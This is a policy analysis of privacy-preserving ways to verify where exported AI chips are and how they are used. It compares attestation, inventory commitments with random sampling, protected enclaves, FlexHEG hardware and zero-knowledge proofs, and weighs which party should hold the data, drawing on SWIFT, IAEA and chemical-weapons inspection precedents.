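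Under the data minimization principle in European privacy law, an organization may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Most chip data isn't personal, so the law doesn't impose this limit on Nvidia. Engineers can still apply the idea to chips by identifying what the verifier needs to know and finding the least information that would establish it and be hard to fake. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly in order of technical difficulty.

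| Method | What the verifier receives | What stays hidden | Whom the parties must still trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed yes or no | One answer per chip or per fleet | Coordinates and all performance data | Whoever works out the answer | About a year |
| Local or neutral verifier | The result of each check | The evidence, from the chip maker | Whoever runs the verifier | Established for Intel processors |
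| Inventory commitment | A short code and a few sampled records | The rest of the inventory | Whoever keeps the sales records | Standard cryptography, but no registry yet |
| Protected analysis | A signed conclusion | Logs, code and tenants' names | The maker of the protected processor | Available on single servers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof of one statement | The data behind the statement | Whoever supplied that data | Too slow for whole training runs |

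### A signed yes or no

The simplest method changes only the last step of a location check. The chip still signs a fresh number and a landmark still times the reply. The landmark's operator then compares the result with a list of permitted countries, deletes the times and sends the official a signed yes or no instead of coordinates. Nvidia receives nothing unless it runs the landmark.

The data center has to trust the landmark's operator to delete the times, but it can reduce that risk. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a device can delay its replies until they only just confirm that it is in the right region. If a chip in Johor always answers a Singapore landmark after 15 milliseconds instead of 1, the reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, rather than within 100. That area includes Bangkok, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City. Hainan, the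 nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so the official can still rule China out.

How much information a chip must disclose depends on what the verifier needs to know. Even a slow reply can be enough to show that a chip is outside China, but an official checking a license for Malaysia may want to confirm that the chip is in Malaysia. Even a fast reply may not distinguish Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, from nearby Singapore.

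The verifier can also ask less often. For the BIS inspections that TechRadar mentions, an answer on the day of the inspection, or once a week, would be enough.

If every chip sent its own yes, the recipient could still count an operator's working chips. The operator could instead send one answer for the whole fleet, but requiring every chip to reply would be too strict. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would lose about 45 chips a year, and an honest operator would fail a weekly test more than half the time. Requiring replies from at least 99% of chips would allow for breakdowns, but up to 100 chips could then disappear without the operator failing the test.

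If a server works out the answer, this method could be ready about as soon as delay checks themselves. Having the chip work out its own location would take longer to develop.

### Moving the verifier away from the chip maker

Intel has already let other parties take over attestation for one of its technologies, Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX creates enclaves, protected areas of a processor's memory that other programs on the computer can't read. Before sending secrets to an enclave, a customer wants proof that it is genuine and runs the right software, which attestation provides.

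In the original scheme, a service run by Intel checked that proof for the customer. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) explains that the scheme used a signature called Enhanced Privacy ID to protect users' privacy. The signature showed that it came from a genuine Intel processor, but not which one. Large companies and service providers nevertheless kept asking to run their own checks. Intel acknowledged that some were reluctant to leave decisions about trust to a third party. Others had networks that couldn't reach the internet.

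In 2018 Intel released the building blocks for a replacement, the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). When a data center sets up a server, it obtains signed certificates from Intel and stores them locally. The enclave later signs a statement about its software, and a local verifier checks the signature against the stored certificates. Intel doesn't take part in individual checks, so it can't log them. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists the original scheme as discontinued.

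The change to DCAP gave customers more privacy from Intel but less from the verifier, because DCAP doesn't offer the same anonymity. Intel recommends it for places where anonymous machines aren't permitted. That makes it a good model for export checks, where the official has to identify the chip.

In a similar arrangement for GPUs, Nvidia would supply certificates, expected firmware values and lists of revoked keys, and a verifier in Kuala Lumpur would use them to check the chips. Nvidia would learn that someone had downloaded the files, but not which chips had replied or how often. Fleet Intelligence sends attestation evidence to Nvidia's own service, so the arrangement would mainly need a second verifier whose results BIS would accept.

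BIS would have little reason to accept a verifier that the operator could alter. The operator could run the verifier inside an enclave, which would sign each result together with a measurement of the program that produced it. BIS would then have to trust the program and the enclave's maker, but not the operator's staff. A neutral organization could also run the verifier, if BIS and the operator could agree on one.

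### Committing to an inventory and revealing samples

An operator can also use a cryptographic commitment to promise that its inventory is complete and correct without handing it over. The operator can't change the committed inventory afterward, and the verifier can't read it until the operator reveals it.

The operator first writes a record for each chip, containing the chip's serial number, its site and a long random number. It runs each record through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Changing one character changes the code completely, and nobody can work backward from the code to the record. The random number stops an outsider from hashing every plausible serial number until one produces a matching code.

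The operator then joins the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single code remains. For 10,000 chips this takes 14 rounds. The last code, usually 32 bytes long, commits the operator to the whole list. To reveal one chip, the operator sends its record and 14 intermediate codes, which total 448 bytes. The verifier uses them to recalculate the final code and learns nothing about the other 9,999 chips.

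The verifier must choose the sample at random after receiving the commitment, or the operator could prepare only the records it expects to reveal. Each sampled chip then has to pass an identity and location check.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 listed chips are missing and the verifier samples 300. The first chip is present with probability 9,900/10,000, the second with probability 9,899/9,999 if the first was present, and so on. The probability that all 300 are present is the product of 300 such fractions:

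(9,900 ÷ 10,000) × (9,899 ÷ 9,999) × … × (9,601 ÷ 9,701) ≈ 0.05

The sample therefore includes at least one missing chip with a probability of about 95%. Smaller thefts are harder to find:

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 50 | 78% | About 580 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 500 | Almost 100% | About 60 |

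In a large fleet, the sample size needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 were missing, a sample of about 300 would be enough, and the operator would reveal only 0.3% of its inventory. Sampling can't reliably catch someone who takes ten chips, but that few would add little to a country's computing power.

The verifier can check the sample without software. Avellar and Grunewald propose "random return requests", in which BIS names a serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from China in time. BIS learns almost nothing about the owner's work, though a host government might dislike companies delivering equipment to a foreign embassy.

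Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers already replace faulty chips and BIS could lend spares. That is plausible for a few requests, but returning 300 chips from a fleet of 10,000 would mean removing more than six times the number that normally need replacing in a year. If BIS requested only 45 chips and 1% of the fleet was missing, it would have about a 36% chance of requesting at least one missing chip.

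Like Nvidia's signed reports, a committed list may leave out smuggled chips, so the verifier should take serial numbers from sales records and ask the operator to produce the matching entries. That requires a central registry like the one Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to create. The registry would also need to record repairs and returns. Otherwise, if the list were a year old, a sample of 300 would on average include one or two chips that the operator had legitimately replaced.

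### Analyzing data inside a protected environment

Checking compliance with rules about users and workloads requires more information than a list of chips provides. An operator could load its records into a protected environment, such as an Intel enclave, which is a part of a processor that keeps data secret even from the computer's owner. A program inside would analyze the records and release only a signed conclusion. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that the verifier can use attestation to confirm which program ran without inspecting the machine.

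This approach would suit the BIS rule on remote access. A protected program could compare ownership records with rental contracts, add together the two 400-chip rentals in the earlier example, and report that one customer was over the limit. It wouldn't have to give Nvidia the operator's full customer list. If every customer was below the limit, the program would report only that.

The program can't detect whether the reseller lied about its customers. Attestation shows that a particular program processed the data, but not that the data was true.

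Researchers have proposed several ways to make false records of computing work easier to catch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The operator must later show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. This provides evidence of what the chips did, but others must decide whether the work was allowed.

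*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related method for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose. The company sends the customer hashes of the model's state at many points during training. The customer can later choose some of the segments between those points, and a protected environment repeats them to check whether they lead to the promised result. Because this check happens afterward, the training itself can run on ordinary chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeating parts of a country's declared work in a data center that both sides trust, which would report only whether the declaration was correct. But everything needed to repeat the work would have to enter that data center, and according to the study, some of it could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

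The technology is further along for small jobs than for large ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates protected inference as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. It found the basic technology at several cloud providers, but none of the four AI vendors it examined offered protected inference through their standard programming interfaces. For training, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls scale the central limitation, because Nvidia's protected environments didn't yet support work spread over many GPUs. That limitation matters less for compliance checks, since a month of rental records and telemetry would fit on one ordinary server.

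Security is a bigger concern, since the operator has the machine in its own building and Nvidia's version isn't built to withstand advanced physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that researchers also sometimes find serious flaws that attackers can exploit without touching the hardware. They conclude that the technology may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to break it would be hard to hide, but probably not against a capable government with unrestricted access to the hardware.

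### FlexHEG: a supervisor sealed in with the chip

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would build stronger protection into the hardware. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip and monitor the data going in and out. A sealed enclosure would protect both and erase their secret keys if someone tried to open it. The guarantee processor could issue a signed certificate that a rule had been followed, and the details would never leave the device.

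Petrie and Aarne work through the example of proving that a training run stayed below a limit. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs. When the chip sends results to another chip, the processor attaches its tally, so the second chip's record includes the work that produced those results. A single running total would count some work twice. If one chip did 2,000 operations and sent the result to a second, which did 1,000 more and sent it back, the first chip could record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Each processor therefore keeps a separate tally for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, this list would take up only about 30 megabytes. At the end, the owner can publish a statement as brief as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations".

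A developer could try to cheat by splitting one large run into several and bringing the half-trained model back in as "new data". To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors check incoming data or that the system delay it, for months if necessary.

Petrie and Aarne would also let the guarantee processor classify workloads from power use and communication patterns, much like the classifiers described earlier. A developer might have to reveal secret work to show that an alarm was false. To avoid this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer find a harmless program that triggers the same alarm and show the verifier that program instead. This might work for an occasional false alarm, but probably not for an operator that gets dozens a day.

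The original FlexHEG idea was even more private. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the device would have enforced the rules by itself, without any authority knowing who owned it or where it was. The report abandons this for early versions because no chip can detect a user's intentions and nobody could justify that much trust in untested hardware. Inspectors would have to visit occasionally, so they would need a registry of owners and locations.

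FlexHEG could also bring back the fear of an off switch, because in one version the guarantee processor blocks the chip unless the owner installs an update every few months. The report suggests that a verification-only version, with no forced updates, would probably come closest to the original aim of protecting privacy. A customer worried about sovereignty would have good reason to insist on it.

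FlexHEG is still mostly a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual", though Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering at the frontier. If chip makers started in January 2027, the process would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Replacing a server's network card with a FlexHEG version could be faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the devices can't provide information about data centers that don't have them.

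### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The party making the proof (the prover) turns a calculation into a large set of equations and commits to the values in them. The verifier then tests the equations at points the prover couldn't predict. False values would almost certainly fail this test, and passing it doesn't reveal the values.

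For the remote-access rule, an operator could commit to its customer ledger and prove that no company from a restricted country rents more than 12 million TPP, without showing the verifier any names or contracts. The proof needs only additions and comparisons, so it should be practical with existing methods. As with protected analysis, the operator could still have put false entries in the ledger.

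Proofs about AI training take far more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds and that producing it is the bottleneck. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

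Proving takes less computation if the training changes only a small part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for a method that trains small additions to an existing model, and 31.2 seconds when the additions were twice as large. At the faster rate, one machine proving 10,000 steps in sequence would need about 47 hours. A laptop could check the final proof, which is about 4 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second.

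Better hardware would help, but speeding up one part of the process has limited value. In the fine-tuning test, polynomial calculations took about 28% of the proving time. Even a chip that did them instantly would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast.

Liang and colleagues' method proves how a finished model scores on a test, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, an auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing its weights. Because the developer commits first, it can't adjust the model to the questions. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main components of the calculation, tested separately, so a complete proof would take longer. The proof could help a regulator test a model's abilities, but it doesn't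 show where the model was trained or how many chips the training used.

Zero-knowledge proofs might also be used to verify location. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that a GPU is in a US data center without revealing which one. In its method, a device exchanges encrypted messages with several verifiers, and the timing of the messages is consistent with many possible locations. The device commits to the encryption key in advance. It can later prove a statement about where it was, such as "not in this region at noon yesterday", while keeping the rest secret.

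This work is purely theoretical. The general version needs equipment that can send and measure quantum signals, and it assumes that the verifiers follow the rules, even if they are curious. A version with ordinary signals works against a single cheater. Several cheaters working together can defeat any location check that relies on ordinary signals alone, because each can answer the landmark nearest to it. Trusted hardware is one way to prevent this, so practical location checks depend on a key that can't leave the chip.

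### What investigators would lose

An investigator who receives only a "no" cannot tell whether the chip is in China, the landmark failed, or the operator changed its network. A year of telemetry could show whether one server or 800 stopped reporting, and whether they overheated first. Minimal answers also make it harder to notice patterns across companies. A system designed to keep serial numbers secret would make discoveries like Bloomberg's tracing of the Shanghai rack less likely.

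A narrow system can also miss problems that its designers didn't anticipate. A system built only to check location, for example, would not have helped when BIS began to restrict remote access.

Operators could keep the detailed logs on site, where investigators would read them only after an incident. Petrie and Aarne compare this to an aircraft's black box. The operator would regularly send a hash of the logs, so that it couldn't rewrite them later. An unexplained "no" would entitle the investigator to a week of records for the chips concerned, and a second might lead to a visit. The operator could still destroy the logs, but that would be suspicious.

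*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that investigators also use inspections, security cameras and records from companies that supply data centers, and recommends checking building plans for hidden rooms. Some of these methods are more intrusive than telemetry, since a camera may record employees at work. An operator might therefore prefer to disclose a little more data in exchange for fewer inspections.

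### The chip maker's key

Most of these methods still rely on the chip maker to certify which keys belong to genuine chips. Even under DCAP, Intel supplies the certificates and the lists of revoked keys. If Nvidia did the same for a verifier in Kuala Lumpur, it would no longer see the results, but it could still make a genuine chip fail by revoking its key. The US government could pressure it to do so. Nvidia could also certify a key that did not belong to a real chip, which would let someone produce false answers.

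A zero-knowledge proof shows that a conclusion follows from the data, but if the data includes a chip's identity, someone still has to vouch for that identity. Even BIS staff who received a chip by courier might use its key to confirm that nobody had switched the label.

Customers can limit the chip maker's power over the keys. A host government could record each chip's public key when the chip enters the country, which would expose a later substitution. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also consider using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, with decisions by majority vote, and requiring several parties to approve each update. These precautions would make secret interference harder, but an operator that needs new chips would still depend on the company that makes them.

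## Who should hold the data

Even a check that collects little data needs some organization to receive it, store it and decide who else may see it. This custodian could be the operator, the chip maker, the exporting government, the host government, or an independent or international body. A good custodian understands the data, gains nothing by misusing it and notices when someone cheats. The other parties have to accept the custodian, foreign governments shouldn't be able to seize its records easily, and anyone it harms needs a remedy.

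| Custodian | Technical competence | Conflict of interest | Legal exposure | Ability to detect cheating | Acceptability | Remedies for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | High for its own site | It is the party under suspicion | Host country's law; US pressure through chip supply | Low | High for tenants, low for the US | Tenants can sue under their contracts |
| Chip maker | Highest | It sells to the companies it checks | Law of its home country | High for enrolled chips | Fair for the US, very low for China | Operators have a contract, tenants don't |
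| Exporting government | Limited by staff and budget | It uses chips as diplomatic leverage | Its own courts and legislature | Good records, poor local access | Low for many hosts | Weak for foreigners |
| Host government | Varies | It wants chips and investment | Its own law | Good local access, poor records | Depends on relations with the US | Local courts |
| Independent auditor | Nobody has accredited any yet | Depends on who pays | Ordinary subpoenas | Good with sales records and access | Fairly high | Lawsuits and loss of accreditation |
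| International body | Governments would have to build it | Politics among members | Usually immune | Good with sales records and access | Potentially highest | Limited by immunity |

### The operator

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) favors having cloud companies carry out checks for the government, and notes that they already do something similar when they report child sexual abuse material. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would have them identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power. The provider wouldn't need to look at a customer's code or data, because the order states how much computing power the customer wants.

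Under this arrangement, information about tenants stays with a company that already has it and that the tenants can sue. But a dishonest operator would hold the evidence against itself. If Megaspeed had kept the only record of its chips, investigators would have had little to compare it with.

Congress has nevertheless considered trusting some operators. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a version of the Chip Security Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), that would accept periodic statements from US-headquartered companies that all their chips are accounted for. These companies would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Companies headquartered elsewhere, such as a German neocloud, might also qualify, but only if the US Commerce Department considered them reliable.

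### The chip maker

Nvidia already holds the data that Fleet Intelligence collects. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that chip makers set up the landmark servers for location checks. Chip makers know the firmware and control the keys, so they could start sooner than anyone else.

Besides its interest in its customers' business, a chip maker has a reason not to look too hard for smuggling, because it loses a buyer whenever it finds some. A supplier with a customer as large as Megaspeed may too readily believe that missing chips are in storage. The threat of prosecution gives the supplier a reason to investigate, and Nvidia did eventually stop selling to Megaspeed.

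Nvidia is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report directly to Jensen Huang, according to TechRadar. That gives compliance more weight within the company, but the officer will still answer to the person in charge of sales.

If each chip maker kept its own records, an operator using both Nvidia and AMD chips would have to deal with two systems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several sets of compliance rules. Nvidia might therefore welcome a shared custodian, even though it would lose some control.

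### The exporting government

Most proposals for government custody involve a chip registry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, with auditors looking for missing chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies set up the registry and track each chip from the factory to its destruction.

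Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a registry of chips and their owners, which investigators could use to spot contradictions between companies' reports. They acknowledge that the registry might not cover chips resold from one foreign country to another, because BIS would need help from the resellers and their governments.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department demand information for its record of exported chips from companies that hold export licenses or other authorizations. The House amendment would let Commerce demand it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export or physical security, which might include a security contractor at a data center in Johor.

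The amendment also has more safeguards than the Senate bill. It applies the confidentiality rules of existing export law, which generally keep company information from the public, though not from Congress. Commerce would have to propose ways to apply the requirements in countries whose data localization laws require certain data to stay in the country. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

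A version of the act may soon become law. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved its inclusion. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The final wording on chip records may still differ from the June amendment.

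BIS would struggle to run a large registry. Avellar and Grunewald call its budget relatively small and its technology outdated. They doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would fully solve these problems.

A government database could also leak. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites a 2015 case in which hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. It predicts that AI developers will be especially reluctant to share data about their hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that combined records of computing use would attract commercial and government spies. An official could also leave to work for a competitor and take valuable knowledge with them.

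BIS doesn't compete with neoclouds, but the US government bargains over access to chips. In trade talks with Malaysia, US negotiators would benefit from knowing exactly how many American chips Malaysia depends on and when they will need replacing.

### The host government

Several proposals would give national governments a role in tracking chips within their borders. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to identify stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that owners register their chips with a central regulator and update the record after every sale. Under the same proposal, data centers that use more than one megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 H100s, might also have to register. The paper estimates that either registry could be ready in less than a year.

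A host government has local enforcement powers that a foreign custodian lacks. Malaysian officials can get a warrant to search a warehouse in Johor, and customs officers can stop a shipment at the port. But they can't know which chips should be in the warehouse without sales records, so Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of buyers.

A host government may not want to find violations. If it has spent years trying to attract data centers, it could lose investment and future chip deliveries by exposing a large smuggling operation. Some governments also back data center operators, as the United Arab Emirates does with G42.

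Tenants may trust the host government even less than they trust Nvidia. A foreign newspaper that rents chips to analyze leaked documents would have good reason to fear a registry that names users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses the risk that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip records, and raises the question of whether a registry could exempt small users.

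### Auditors and international bodies

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to inspect data centers and review suppliers' customer checks. BIS could give the auditors secure access to its unpublished shipment records. No such accreditation system exists yet. Auditors could expand enforcement without a large increase in government staff, but an auditor that depends on an operator for repeat business might overlook problems. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning auditors itself and changing them every few years.

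*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chip manufacturers report their production and sales to an international technical body, which could work like the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement. These are poor models for a custodian of the data because member governments use them to coordinate export controls, and neither has inspectors. The paper also calls for surprise audits, which would require an organization more like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

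An important advantage of an international organization is that its member states usually grant it immunity and agree not to search its archives, so BIS couldn't simply subpoena its records as it could Nvidia's. But the same immunity would make it hard for a neocloud to sue if one of the organization's employees leaked its inventory. The founding treaty would need to create another way for the neocloud to get compensation.

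### SWIFT: a second party that checks requests

SWIFT is a bank-owned Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between financial institutions worldwide. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena large amounts of SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing. The Treasury could do this easily because SWIFT kept a copy of its messages in the United States. European bank customers learned of the program from newspapers in 2006.

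SWIFT later reorganized its network so that messages between European banks were no longer stored in the United States, and the US government then needed Europe's cooperation to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but approved a revised version that July.

Under the revised agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks whether the request explains why the data is necessary and is as narrow as possible. SWIFT hands over the data only after Europol approves. Treasury analysts may search the data only for terrorism investigations and must already have a reason to suspect the person they are searching for. They must delete unused data within five years. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can block a search.

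Europol was a weaker safeguard than it seemed. It had approved every request, but its data-protection supervisors inspected the arrangement within months and found the written requests too vague to check properly. Europol also receives leads from the program, so it benefits when data is shared. A Malaysian agency that checked BIS's requests for chip data might face similar pressure to approve them if a refusal could delay the country's next shipment.

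The comparison with SWIFT is weakest on bargaining power. SWIFT is a European company and could move its European data out of the United States. Nvidia is American, so an American company would still control the data even if Nvidia moved its servers to Frankfurt. European governments would have to rely on their importance as buyers for leverage. The need for past records also differs. Payment investigators need them because nobody can repeat an old transfer. An official who wants to know whether a chip is still in Frankfurt can check again today, so there is much less reason to hand over data in bulk.

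### Nuclear safeguards: confidential checks of declared material

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each country declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they measure on site. They also use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits.

The model agreement for most of these inspections, known as INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. It requires the IAEA to request only the information it needs and to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors may share what they learn only with colleagues who need it, and the agency's governing board receives only limited details. A country can also ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so the documents never leave. A neocloud could similarly show its customer contracts to an auditor on its own premises.

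*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites INFCIRC/153 as a precedent for confidentiality. It also cites the "third party rule" in intelligence sharing, which bars a service from passing on another service's information without its permission. Both precedents would matter if several governments gave a chip custodian their own evidence about smuggling.

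Nuclear inspections also show the danger of examining only what a country declares. Avellar and Grunewald note that this approach contributed to the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before 1991. The agency later began using a wider range of information about each country. In the early 1990s, it demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium, but North Korea refused.

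A custodian that accepts intelligence from governments can also become a tool for them. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at Iraqi missile sites. In 1999, *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' monitoring system without the UN's knowledge. If the United States supplied all the equipment for checking chips abroad, host governments would want their own engineers to examine it.

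Unlike uranium, chips can be used remotely from another country, so an inspector might find every GPU in place while a banned company was using them all. A nuclear-style custodian would also need access to customer records, most of which belong to private companies that have not signed a treaty.

### Chemical-weapons inspections: hiding what inspectors don't need

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers thousands of ordinary factories, because many chemicals used in weapons also have peaceful uses. Companies feared that foreign inspectors would steal their recipes. The treaty therefore allows managed access, which lets a site hide sensitive things as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

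A country can demand a challenge inspection if it suspects another of cheating. During the inspection, the site's staff may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit a chemical test to whether a banned substance is present, so that the result doesn't reveal what else is in the mixture. Inspectors can ask to enter a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. If the site restricts their access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

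The same approach could work well for checking a chip's location. A neocloud could switch off its monitoring screens, cover the customer labels on its racks and let an inspector choose 50 chips at random. Each chip would have to sign a fresh number, and the inspector would collect the 50 signed responses without seeing any utilization data.

It would work much less well for checking what the chips do. A chemist can look for a banned substance, but the calculations in a banned training run may look the same as those in a permitted one, and turning off the screens would hide the evidence.

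The convention also lets a special commission consider disputes between member states over breaches of confidentiality, but it shields the inspecting organization from liability for leaks by its staff. A 1998 US law partly fills this gap by letting American companies claim compensation from their own government if inspectors take their property, including trade secrets. Malaysia or Germany could offer data center operators similar protection if it let foreign inspectors in.

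But companies can't assume that a challenge system will be used. In the convention's first 25 years, no country requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because accusing another country could badly damage diplomatic relations. Random checks of chips would avoid that problem because nobody would have to make an accusation.

### Dividing the job

No single party has all the information and access that a check requires. The chip maker has the keys, the exporting government can obtain the sales records, the host government can enter the building, and the operator knows its tenants. Giving all of this to one organization would make cheating easier to detect, but that organization would then have far more than it needs.

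Suppose BIS and Malaysia agreed on an accredited auditor to check 4,000 GPUs in Johor. BIS would supply the serial numbers from export records, and Nvidia would supply the certificates that identify genuine chips. The auditor would check the chips' location once a week and send the same short result to BIS and the Malaysian government. If 12 chips did not respond, the operator would have a few days to produce repair records or show where they were. After that, American and Malaysian officials could visit together.

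The operator would keep its performance data and customer files. If BIS suspected a violation of the remote-access rule, the auditor could read the relevant contracts on site and report only whether the customer was over the limit. Malaysia could review the request first, as Europol does for payment data, but would need enough detail to judge it.

This arrangement would be slower than Nvidia's present system, and any of the parties could obstruct it. A smuggler might also benefit from several days' warning. The arrangement would still be a better starting point than a global registry, because private auditors could begin work under an agreement between two governments. If the auditors proved reliable, other countries could adopt the same standard.

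### Rules for any custodian

A custodian's rules should list the questions it may use the data to answer, such as whether a chip is genuine, where it is and whether it still belongs to the declared owner. They should forbid using the data for pricing, sales or product design. Governments should also have to promise not to use it in trade talks, though such a promise would be hard to enforce.

Staff who handle the data should have no sales targets, and sales staff should have no access to it. Anyone who leaves the custodian should have to wait, perhaps a year, before joining a competitor of the companies whose records they handled. Nvidia would find it difficult to separate sales from data handling. According to Martin, its customer and partner teams are helping to put the new measures into effect. Their involvement makes a clear rule more important, though it doesn't mean they can read telemetry.

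The custodian should log who made each search, which company it concerned and why it was made. It should regularly send a copy of this log to an outside auditor, because an employee who can misuse the data may also be able to delete the evidence. The auditor should investigate unusual searches and test whether old data has been deleted.

Retention periods should depend on the type of data. A weekly location check produces only 52 results per chip each year. The custodian could keep these for five years, as US export rules require for many records, with little risk to the operator. The custodian needs the minute-by-minute readings only when a specific investigation requires them, and should delete them when that investigation ends.

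Before signing a contract, tenants should receive a list of the data that leaves the data center. If the custodian later discloses data that someone could connect to a particular tenant, the operator should pass on a warning to that tenant. Investigators may need to delay the warning, but a judge or another independent official should set an end date, because a temporary delay could easily become permanent.

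An appeal has to be fast because an operator could lose its next delivery over a false alarm. The auditor could retest the chips or direct a live video tour. Avellar and Grunewald describe tours in which staff carry a camera through the building and the auditor asks them to open particular racks or hold up a code. To fake a tour, an AI-generated video would have to respond convincingly to each unexpected request. Deliveries should normally continue until someone has decided the appeal.

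The comparison below covers only what is publicly known. Nvidia may have stricter internal rules or separate agreements with some customers.

| Rule | Nvidia's present practice | US record under the House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Its general cloud terms, if they apply, allow broad use to improve services | Meant to detect diversion, with no explicit ban on other official uses |
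| Separation from sales | New compliance chief, but no announced ban on access by sales staff | None required, though Commerce also promotes American exports |
| Access logs | No announced log of searches by Nvidia staff | None required |
| Retention | 365 days by default, with a choice for operators under the voluntary service | No deletion date |
| Notice to tenants | The general terms leave it to the operator | None required |
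| Outside audit | Anyone can inspect the agent's code, but Nvidia has announced no audit of how it uses the data | Reports to Congress about the technology, not about who has read the records |
| Appeal | No announced procedure | Companies may get time to verify or repair a failed check, but ordinary court review is mostly unavailable |

Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia could adopt most of these rules by adding them to the terms that operators accept when they enroll. The terms could also give tenants the right to enforce the rules that protect them. A hospital in Frankfurt could then sue Nvidia for misusing its data, even though the hospital rents its chips from an operator.
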